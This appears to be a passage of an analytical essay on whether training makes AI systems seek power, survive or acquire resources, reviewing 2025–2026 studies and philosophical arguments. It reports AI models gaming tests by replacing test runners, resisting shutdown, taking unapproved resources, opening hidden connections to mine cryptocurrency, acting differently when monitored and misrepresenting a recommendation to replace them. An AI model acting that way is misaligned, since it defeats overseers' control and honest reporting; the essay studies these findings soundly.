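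What a model says it would do in a scenario may also differ from what it would actually do. One InstrumentalEval prompt asks how the model would handle climate sceptics at a conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that offers some covert steps may just be answering the question. Conversely, a model might answer carefully but behave differently when it has tools and a difficult task. *Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026), records what agents do at a computer terminal, but it tests finished models, so it cannot isolate the effect of training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that tests built around an obvious crisis cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to the scenario.

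An earlier Anthropic study, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), shows more directly how much the reward matters. It compares models at different stages of reinforcement learning on 65 questions about traits such as a desire for power or self-preservation. Two models rewarded according to the general principle of doing what is good for humanity consistently said they had no interest in either. A model trained on human feedback and one trained on the company's original written principles expressed more of these desires. All four had gone through reinforcement learning, so the amount of optimization alone does not explain the difference. These too were only statements, and a model rewarded for saying it has no interest in power may have learned only to say so.

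### Training agents that can act

Several studies from 2026 trained models on programming tasks with real tools and then observed the models' behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used tasks whose scoring a model could exploit, but did not tell the models how. Both of their models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, a task-specific method that earned a large reward.

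Cheating also became more common on some tasks unlike those in training, including a game against a chess program. But the models often stopped after trying the first exploit they found, even when a better one was easy to find. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. The researchers found no sign of a strong general drive for reward.

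One test concerned resources directly, giving the model a chance to speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. As training on other tasks continued, the model cheated more and more on this test. However, it also found methods the researchers had not expected, mainly doing long calculations in advance and reusing the results during the timed run. A model that does this can get a high score without acquiring extra resources.

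The same models also took six tests of wider misconduct, such as sabotage and disabling a monitor. Misconduct rates stayed near zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitoring test both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov warn that they may have trained the models too briefly, or on tasks too similar to each other, to produce wider misconduct.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used some of the same environments to test whether earlier training could prevent cheating. They taught versions of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then measured cheating on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% during reinforcement learning. The versions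 taught the rules also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules in conversation.

On short written tasks unlike the programming ones, however, the versions with rules cheated only about half as often as the original model after the same training. In a separate test of harmful actions by agents, rewarding cheating raised the rate of harmful actions only slightly. So the effect of rewarding cheating was strong on tasks like those in training and much weaker on other tasks, where the earlier rules still had some influence. All these results come from a single small model.

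#### Learning what the grader wants

OpenAI's o3 provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a more general side-behaviour. As described earlier, when versions of o3 were trained on invented documents about what the grader rewarded, later versions sided with the grader more than early ones did. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for a test in which the model must promise not to use a restricted tool and then needs that tool to finish its task.

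| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version breaks promise | Late version breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

With more training, the model's behaviour depended more on what it believed the grader wanted. It broke its promise more often when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and less often when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Someone who tested only one of these beliefs could have concluded that reinforcement learning makes models dishonest, or that it makes them honest. Satisfying the grader helps with almost any graded task, so it is much closer to a general-purpose means than locking ramps is.

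Unlike the OLMo-3 study, this one measured a behaviour that training had probably rewarded many times, and the result fits the narrower prediction. But the promise test compares two versions from one training run, and the trend's strength on the programming tests varied by task. Early versions also searched for or read the grading program in some tests, so not every sign of interest in the grader first appeared late in training.

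### When the reward is indifferent

A behaviour can also become more common even if it earns no more reward than an acceptable alternative. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave an open model the aim of helping as many people as possible over time, and knowledge of how oversight works. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following company rules that made it less helpful, such as a rule to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed a cheap one. They monitored every rewarded episode, so a model that followed the rules only when monitored would have earned the same reward as one that always followed them.

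Before reinforcement learning, the model followed the rules slightly more often when monitored, with a gap of at most 18 percentage points in any of the three environments. Afterwards, the average gap was between 43 and 95 points. Training had rewarded obedience under monitoring and put no direct pressure on the model's behaviour when it was unmonitored. After the same training, a control version without the implanted aims showed no such gap in two environments, and its gap in the third came mostly from ordinary rule-following. The effect of training therefore depended on the model's initial aims as well as the reward.

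The same reinforcement learning strengthened one behaviour associated with instrumental convergence but slightly weakened another, which was measured in a separate test of self-preservation. In this test, the agent had to summarize a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. It misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of episodes before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards, depending on the training environment. When it did so, it usually cited the disruption to the executives it served, and rarely its own survival.

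Sometimes instrumental-looking behaviour appears during training without anyone testing for it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent model called ROME, reports that a firewall alerted the developers to unusual traffic from their training servers. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and the developers also found computing power diverted to mining cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either, and the report calls them "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning with tools. The incident shows that an agent can take resources during training without being told to. But it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would have raised the agent's score, and the mining could be a by-product of the agent trying out many commands, in which case it was not instrumental. A single incident also can't show whether such behaviour became more frequent as training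 went on.

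## When a model shows such behaviour, is its usefulness the cause?

According to the necessity claim, systems develop side-behaviours *because* those behaviours help them reach their training objective. Finding a system that does something helpful is therefore not enough to support the claim. For example, ROME's cryptocurrency mining looked like a way of acquiring resources, but it may have had nothing to do with the agent's task.

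If a behaviour arose because it was useful, it would have been absent or rarer had it not been useful. Researchers can test this in two ways. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a key that opens a locked door. They can remove the door and see whether the trained agent still fetches the key. If it stops, the agent was responding to what the key could do for it at the time. They can also train a new agent in a building where keys never open anything. If that agent ignores keys, the key's usefulness during training helped produce the original agent's behaviour. The necessity claim is about what training produces, so it needs the kind of evidence that retraining provides. Retraining a large model is expensive, and most experiments on language models change only the situation a finished model faces.

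The table lists some reasons why an agent might take a key. More than one can be true of the same agent.

| Possible cause | Why the agent takes the key | A change that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Present usefulness | It predicts that the key will open the door | Remove the door |
| Unclear instructions | Its user told it to reach the square and also to touch nothing | Say which instruction matters more |
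| Imitation | Characters in its training text usually pick up keys | Give it the role of a character who would not |
| Habit | Keys opened doors in its training, perhaps in a different task | Train it among keys that open nothing |
| By-product | It learned to sweep up everything along one wall, and the key lies there | Move the key |

### By-products and spandrels

Evolutionary biologists have argued about by-products for decades. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticized colleagues who divided an organism into separate traits and proposed a story about how natural selection had favoured each one. Their title refers to the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the domes of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. These spaces are a by-product of the arches, but artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think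 the architect had designed the arches around them. Biologists now call a trait that arose as a by-product a spandrel.

A spandrel can be useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model in which selection acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and large brains evolve as a by-product. In the model, larger brains are beneficial early in human evolution and slightly harmful later, but they are a by-product throughout. So evidence that a trait helps its owner is not enough to show that selection favoured the trait for that reason.

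By-products arise because traits are connected. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* explains that selection on one trait can change others that are merely correlated with it. The same can happen in a neural network, where one parameter usually affects many behaviours. Suppose a single parameter sets both how often an agent searches a drawer and how often it presses a nearby switch, so that it does each with probability p. Searching adds 0.5 to its score and pressing the switch subtracts 0.1. The expected total is 0.5p − 0.1p = 0.4p, so training raises p until the agent presses the switch almost every time, even though pressing it lowers the score. If the switch happened to turn off a camera, an observer might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to avoid being watched.

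If the two actions had had separate parameters, training would have kept the searching and removed the switch-pressing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected similarly to the example from Venice, arguing that the builders could have filled those spaces in several ways and chose this one largely for its looks. Calling something a by-product therefore requires evidence that it was tied to something else. The biologist John Maynard Smith still regarded adaptation as the core of biology, but he thought Gould and Lewontin's criticism had been healthy because it forced biologists to provide evidence for their stories.

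### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The best-known evidence that language models protect themselves comes from a 2025 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines the study in detail. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

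Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a July 2025 reanalysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, attributes the behaviour to conflicting instructions. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, which a model that accepted shutdown could not give. The researchers rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions.

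| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User tells the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
| User adds that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The clarified instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs with those instructions, so its true failure rate under them is probably below about 0.3%.

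The 7% figure exaggerates how often the model resisted, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early. In some runs the model did nothing because it thought that was how to accept shutdown. In the version where the user had told the model to allow shutdown, it wondered in 89% of failures whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers got this percentage by having Gemini 2.5 Pro itself classify the recorded reasoning, and they checked a sample of its judgements.

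These results are strong evidence against the idea that the three models valued survival for its own sake, since the models accepted even permanent replacement, but they are much weaker evidence against usefulness as a cause. In an online discussion of the reanalysis, a critic argued that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task follows exactly the logic of instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the finding concerned a narrow kind of instrumental behaviour, in which a model protects a task that a user has just given it. He saw no additional evidence of a more general kind, in which training has made a model preserve itself whenever it has the choice.

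Both points are sound. The experiment shows that usefulness alone was not sufficient to cause resistance, because the models complied after the user clarified the priorities, even though avoiding shutdown would still have helped with the mathematics. It can't show whether confusion alone would have been sufficient. Moving shutdown to the end of the task removed both the conflict between instructions and the usefulness of resisting, so either change could explain the perfect compliance. The experiment also did not include Grok 4, whose resistance was hardest to attribute to unclear wording.

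### Changing only the usefulness

Wiedermann-Möller and Dung designed Instrumental Choices to separate several of these causes. In each of its seven tasks, an agent at a computer terminal has a job to do, an official way of doing it and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services or request an extension. The shortcut is to move credits from another team without the required approval from the finance department. In other tasks, the shortcut is to submit a job under someone else's account or to interfere with the planned shutdown of a machine the agent is using. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it while working.

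Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Each row of the table covers 210 runs.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
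| Success critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions that allowed the agent to take the shortcut, because the shortcut would help complete the job in only one of them. When it would not help, the number of runs in which the agent took it fell from 17 to one, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. If each of those 18 runs had been equally likely to fall in either version, a split this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 times. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the cases cluster in a few models and tasks, but the difference is hard to explain without usefulness. An agent that took shortcuts out of curiosity or confusion would have had no obvious reason to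 avoid the useless ones.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of cases from 4 to 37. The agent then had to choose between breaking a rule and failing, but it still did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs (82%). The increase also depends on the task design, since every task included a way around the block.

Describing success as critical made no difference, but this is weak evidence against usefulness as the cause because the official route was open in that version. Across all the versions with an open route, the models completed 98.9% of their tasks, so even a shortcut that guaranteed success would have raised the chance of success by only about one percentage point. An agent that can succeed honestly has very little reason to cheat, even if success becomes ten times as valuable. Raising the stakes while the official route was blocked would have been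 a better test.

#### Why the same incentive affected models differently

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. All ten models faced the same tasks with the same shortcuts, so the usefulness of the shortcuts can't explain this difference. In one blocked version of the credits task, GPT-5.5 reported that the team was still 500 credits short and left the job unfinished. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later.

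In a follow-up, the two Gemini models attempted three of the tasks with the official route blocked and took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the specific rule in the prompt. Neither change made the shortcut less useful for finishing the job, so whether its usefulness led the models to take it depended on how much weight they gave the rule.

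Wiedermann-Möller and Dung also had three language models review the records of all 86 cases. The review found evidence in 83 of them that the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it wrote that the shortcut was connected to its assignment. The three exceptions include two runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to tamper with anything and the automatic scoring had apparently misread a harmless command. No human has validated the review, and an agent's stated reason may not be its real one. Still, the agents usually tried the permitted route, got stuck and then broke the rule, as one would expect if they were trying to complete their tasks.

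The experiment is good evidence that usefulness *within a task* causes some of this behaviour, but it doesn't show how the models came to respond to usefulness. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded them for finishing jobs by any available route. They may also be imitating resourceful employees in their training text, or working out the consequences each time. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because under all three a model would take fewer shortcuts when they don't help it finish the task. OLMo-3's falling InstrumentalEval scores do track behaviour through training, but they don't identify its cause.

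The experiment also does not show that the models would seek the same means whatever their goals. An agent that takes 500 credits to cover a shortage of 500 needs those credits for its current task. A test for a more general tendency would have to offer the agent credits that its task does not require.

### The same opportunity, a different prompt

Mia Hopman and colleagues (March 2026) placed agents in realistic situations that gave them opportunities to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. Wiedermann-Möller and Dung report that the agents rarely schemed, but that the rates were highly sensitive to short additions to the prompt that promoted agency. Hopman and colleagues counted only the covert pursuit of goals that nobody had given the agent, so their rates are not directly comparable with the 5.1% in Instrumental Choices.

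Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, where they gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted in a real internal deployment setting, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal.

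A hidden goal changes what is useful to the model, but a sentence encouraging agency does not, because the same opportunities still serve the same task. The sentence might make the model think further ahead and notice uses it would otherwise have missed, in which case usefulness is still part of the cause. Or the model might take the sentence as a cue about what sort of character to play.

#### Imitating a character

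The persona explanation is based on the idea that models play characters. A model trained to predict text learns to continue the words of many kinds of speaker, including people who fear death and fictional robots that refuse to be switched off. Later training makes it speak as a helpful assistant, but the assistant may keep some traits of the characters the model learned from. In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah at Anthropic set out a version of this idea, the "persona selection model", to explain why AI assistants might behave like humans.

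Usefulness can be an indirect cause of imitated behaviour, because the behaviour may have been useful to the one being imitated. The supervised door agent picked up the key because a skilled player had done so, and the player did it to open the door. Characters in stories often have good reasons to stay alive, and a model could copy their conclusion that they should stay alive without having any goal that staying alive would serve.

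In experiments on "peer preservation", models act to protect other models from shutdown, possibly for reasons other than usefulness. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California suggested that models may have picked up from human data the instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers. They also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation. Saving another model does not obviously help a model do its own assignment, so imitation is a more natural explanation than usefulness. But nobody can confirm this from the behaviour alone, because a model might also expect the other one to be helpful later.

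A model that resists shutdown because it is imitating a character who fears death would still resist after finishing its task, whereas one that resists only so that it can finish would then have no reason to. In the Google DeepMind experiment, all three models accepted shutdown every time once they had submitted their answers. This is evidence against an imitated fear of death in those models, at least in a plain mathematics exercise. They might imitate a different character in a more dramatic scenario.

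### Keys that open nothing

A habit can continue after it stops being useful. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this with a setup almost identical to the door example. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

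The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the others took it towards the key. Random mistakes would also have brought it closer to the key fairly often, so the 75% is less striking than it seems.

In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, while an agent with no preference between the routes would have done so about half the time. Although the key neither blocked the way nor carried a penalty, the model reached the goal slightly less often than on an identical grid without a key (71% compared with 76%).

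Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. If so, the usefulness of keys in those games helped cause a behaviour that did not help the model. They did not trace the association to the training data, so a simpler attraction to an unusual symbol on the grid could also explain the result.

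The much simpler keys-and-chests agents described earlier, from the early 2020s, are a clearer case because Langosco and colleagues controlled their whole training. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, collecting the surplus keys only delayed the agents' reward. Occasionally an agent even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory display, which showed what it was already carrying.

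Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards. Keys were scarce during training, so the difference hardly mattered. The keys' past usefulness explains why the agent learned to pursue them, but in the new mazes it pursued them whether or not they were still useful.

Such habits can survive because nothing in training distinguishes them from the intended behaviour. The CoinRun agents, for example, ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin, but placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made them much better at pursuing it. A little training in which a habit fails can therefore be enough to weaken it, provided the developers know which habit to look for.

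### When cheating spreads

Training can also spread a behaviour well beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) summarizes a study of this that Anthropic published in November 2025. In environments that Anthropic used to train its real products, models learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. The models then also misbehaved in safety tests and in realistic tasks for agents. Training had rewarded the cheating, but the wider misbehaviour had not been necessary to get that reward.

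One remedy that worked was "inoculation prompting", in which the instructions during training tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The cheat earns the same reward with or without permission, but permission reduces the wider misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour depends on something besides the reward. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to be the sort of system that breaks rules when it cheats against instructions, but learns only how to do a task if cheating is allowed. On this account, the wider misbehaviour is a by-product of learning to cheat.

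Yudelson and Ivanov's models, by contrast, learned to cheat often but showed almost no wider misconduct. Eshuijs and colleagues also point out that Anthropic used closed models and published limited details of their training, so it is hard to know whether other models would respond the same way.

Their own experiments show why a reward may not determine which behaviour a model learns. They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to advise simulated users. Half the users preferred advice that would harm them in the long run, such as encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. A model could earn high rewards from these users by encouraging harmful choices, but also by harmless means, such as improving its tone or making its advice more personal.

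The larger models gave less harmful encouragement when they acted as life coaches (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more when they acted as general-purpose chatbots (+0.81). Further tests showed that the reversal came from features of the environment, such as the role assigned to the model and how openly the prompt revealed which users were easy to exploit. Pleasing the user was useful in both settings, which explains why the models learned to do it but not why some of them did it by giving harmful advice.

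## Does the lack of a counter-argument support the claim?

Taken literally, the necessity claim has a counterexample, because a weather model trained on fixed data develops no side-behaviours. Defenders can narrow the claim to sufficiently capable systems, and nobody has refuted that version. How much the lack of a refutation supports the narrower claim depends on how likely someone would have been to find one if the claim were false.

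### When finding nothing is evidence

The argument from ignorance infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Textbooks usually call this a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares a standard example, that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, with an argument many people would accept, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Drug trials would probably reveal any serious side effects, but nobody has a comparable way of showing that there are no ghosts. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) had already concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments, not unsound ones.

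Bayes' theorem shows how weak. Let h be the probability that we give the claim before anyone looks for a refutation, and d the chance that the search would find one if the claim were false. If the claim is true, there is no sound refutation to find. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of the claim is

h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − d)).

| Chance of finding a refutation if the claim is false | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
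|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 20% | 56% | 12% |
| 0% | 50% | 10% |

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a staff picnic. The organizer reports that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. If everyone has replied, Smith is coming. If nobody has replied, we learn almost nothing from the report. The ghost argument has the same form, so its form can't be what makes it bad. The researchers asked 72 students to rate arguments of this form from 0 to 10. The average was 3.4, but it rose to 6.2 when the evidence came from a library catalogue.

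The claim about sufficiently capable systems belongs near the bottom of the table, partly because it is vague. If its defenders dismiss every system without side-behaviours as not capable enough, no observation could refute it and d is zero. It also covers systems that nobody has built or tested.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that AIs trained by something like present methods would kill everyone once they became more powerful than humans. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could prove wrong. If so, the lack of a refutation gives us little reason to believe their claim. A vague claim can still be true, but it needs other support.

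A claim about *every* system is hard to confirm, although one counterexample would refute it. Suppose researchers examined 100 randomly chosen capable systems and found that all of them sought extra resources. If 3% of capable systems did not seek extra resources, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The finding would therefore be excellent evidence that capable systems *tend* to seek resources, but much weaker evidence that they *must*.

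Failure to prove the claim does not refute it either. If a search for a proof would succeed 20% of the time when the claim is true, an unsuccessful search lowers the claim's probability from 50% to about 44%. If an equally weak, independent search for a refutation also fails, the probability returns to 50%.

Showing that one argument for a conclusion fails doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Tarsney describes Gallow's and Thorstad's work as "primarily negative" in this sense, because they mostly point out gaps in the support for the claim that agents will seek power. Turner likewise distinguishes his criticisms of arguments for AI doom from a positive case that making AI safe will be easy.

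### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof usually lies with the person making the claim. Someone who says that every capable system must seek resources therefore needs to give an argument, and can't just challenge others to disprove it. Someone who says that capable systems will never seek resources also needs an argument. A person who says only that the case is unproven is assessing the argument, without making a claim about AI.

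This convention determines who should argue next, not how probable a claim is. Similarly, Hahn and colleagues argue that theories that explain fallacies by the rules of discussion can't explain why some arguments from ignorance are stronger than others in the same kind of discussion.

Thorstad thinks stronger claims need stronger arguments, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a much stronger argument than the claim that power is useful. He notes that many authors present the case as requiring few assumptions about what artificial agents are like or what they want. Gallow's results suggest that very little follows from so few assumptions. Thorstad adds that the missing assumptions may concern a system's architecture, its capacity to learn and its training environments. For example, a simple agent that maximizes a badly written formula will exploit the formula's mistakes, but a language model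 may understand what its user meant.

Filling in these assumptions gives the argument more ways to fail, because each of them could be false, but it also lets researchers test them.

### Amodei's charge and the replies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accused pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". His essay also covers many other risks. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

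Amodei is responding to the argument that a model trained to pursue many goals in many environments will learn that gaining power helps with most of them, and will then seek power in the real world too. He objects that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such neat arguments turn out to be wrong. He thinks this one assumes that models pursue a single, narrow goal by whatever means work best. He prefers an account like the persona selection model, in which models get their motivations from the text they learn from. Later training can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

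Several critics replied that he was attacking a stronger claim than the one they make. They use an AI that wants only paperclips as a simple example, but one that also wants staples has just as much use for resources. One critic said the claim doesn't require an agent to judge everything by its consequences, since an agent guided by virtues or rules might also conclude that it should become more powerful. Other critics resorted to the argument from capability, that a system without such tendencies would be too weak to do what people want.

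The critics are right that the number of goals makes little difference, but the content of the goals matters, as Thorstad's example of robbing a bank shows. The critics reply that a system that adds up how well it satisfies each goal will soon satisfy most of them almost fully, then spend its remaining resources on whichever is hardest to satisfy. But a rule against taking what belongs to others can work as a limit on the system's actions, and having more resources doesn't remove that limit. Thorstad wants people to state assumptions of this kind, here about whether training produces systems that maximize a total or systems that respect limits.

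The complaint that Amodei chose too strong a target is also only partly fair. Some writers say "inevitably" or "necessarily", and one critic who called his description a straw man also wrote that, by default, some powerful systems would inevitably become misaligned and dangerous. That is still weaker than saying that every system will. Many others argue only that power-seeking is likely, and pointing out that they have no proof doesn't answer them. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk, though he denies that first principles show it to be inevitable "or even probable".

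His own, more moderate version of the worry is that models already develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of these behaviours may be both persistent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate rebellious AIs from science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. This version doesn't depend on power being useful for most goals. But the prediction that something will go wrong for one reason or another is also hard to refute, so the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence for it. Its support comes from misbehaviour that developers have already observed, such as deception and cheating.

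### Counting the goals that training might find

The argument about power needs a reason to expect training to produce systems with dangerous goals. In a report on scheming, Carlsmith set out one based on counting the possibilities. The argument is that almost any long-term aim could give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. High-scoring schemers therefore outnumber high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

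The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parody. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and each answer could be any of 19,999 sums. If we picked a function at random from all those that give the right answers to the 992 examples, it would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. By this counting argument, trained networks should almost always fail on new problems, yet they usually succeed. Networks can represent the bad solutions, but ordinary training avoids them. By deliberately rewarding failure on new data, researchers have found networks that are almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else.

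Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. As in Thorstad's Dreamland, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. This probability has no definite value until we know how the chord will be chosen. It is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

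Carlsmith replied that he prefers a looser argument, which he admits is not very rigorous. There seem to be many ways for a high-scoring system to be a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training avoids schemers. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Suppose we then learn that Bob spent last week's free time playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but we have learned little about what he eats. Similarly, finding that training avoids functions that fail on new problems need not tell us whether it avoids schemers. For example, training might tend to produce simple solutions, and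 a schemer's goal could be simple.

So the parody is a good objection to treating a count as a forecast, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Carlsmith agrees with Belrose and Pope that good evidence about which solutions training favours would quickly outweigh any count. Belrose and Pope think that such evidence already exists and points away from scheming. They note, for instance, that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Researchers can investigate that claim without deciding how to count goals.

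*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position between them. Its author regards these arguments as a kind of argument from ignorance, but grants that they provide some evidence, which weakens the further the count is from how training really works. A critic objected that goals friendly to humans would be a tiny share of the total under almost any way of counting. The author suggested in reply that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because it does not choose sequences at random.

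### Diagnostic dilution

Another way to fill the gap is to reason from a broader class. If goal-directed agents in general tend to remove threats, perhaps a particular goal-directed AI will too. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* argues that MIRI's essay makes a mistake of this kind. "Diagnostic dilution" means replacing specific information with something vaguer that follows from it, then drawing a conclusion that the specific information doesn't support.

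Suppose you wonder how many children a stranger has. The number is a non-negative integer that a computer can store in 32 bits, and more than 99.9% of such integers are above a million. It would be absurd to conclude that the stranger probably has over a million children, because that ignores the fact that you are counting children. The AI example is a system that builds football stadiums. It deals with suppliers, negotiates over planning permission and does many other things that look goal-directed. When we imagine it building stadiums successfully, it doesn't have to eliminate people, even though according to instrumental convergence, goal-directed systems often eliminate agents that threaten them.

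One commenter replied with a bound on how badly this kind of reasoning can mislead. Let X be the narrow class, Y the broader class that contains it and A the outcome. Then

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X).

If 95% of goal-directed systems eliminate threats but only 10% of stadium builders do, stadium builders can make up at most 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%, of goal-directed systems. Judging a system by the broader class therefore goes badly wrong only when the system is an unusual member, as when a reported cat turns out to be a tiger. The commenter thought that systems carrying out long, complex tasks were typical goal-directed systems, not exceptions.

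The bound is correct, but it can't settle the dispute, because nobody has a real population to take the 95% from. The author replied that the "goal-directed agents" in the argument come from a thought experiment with no clear distribution, in which any particular kind of useful system might be extremely rare. Another commenter on *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* traced the error in the example about children to the assumption that all integers are equally likely. Most 32-bit integers in real programs are small, so a better distribution would have given a much less silly answer. For AI, a better distribution would describe the systems developers are likely to train.

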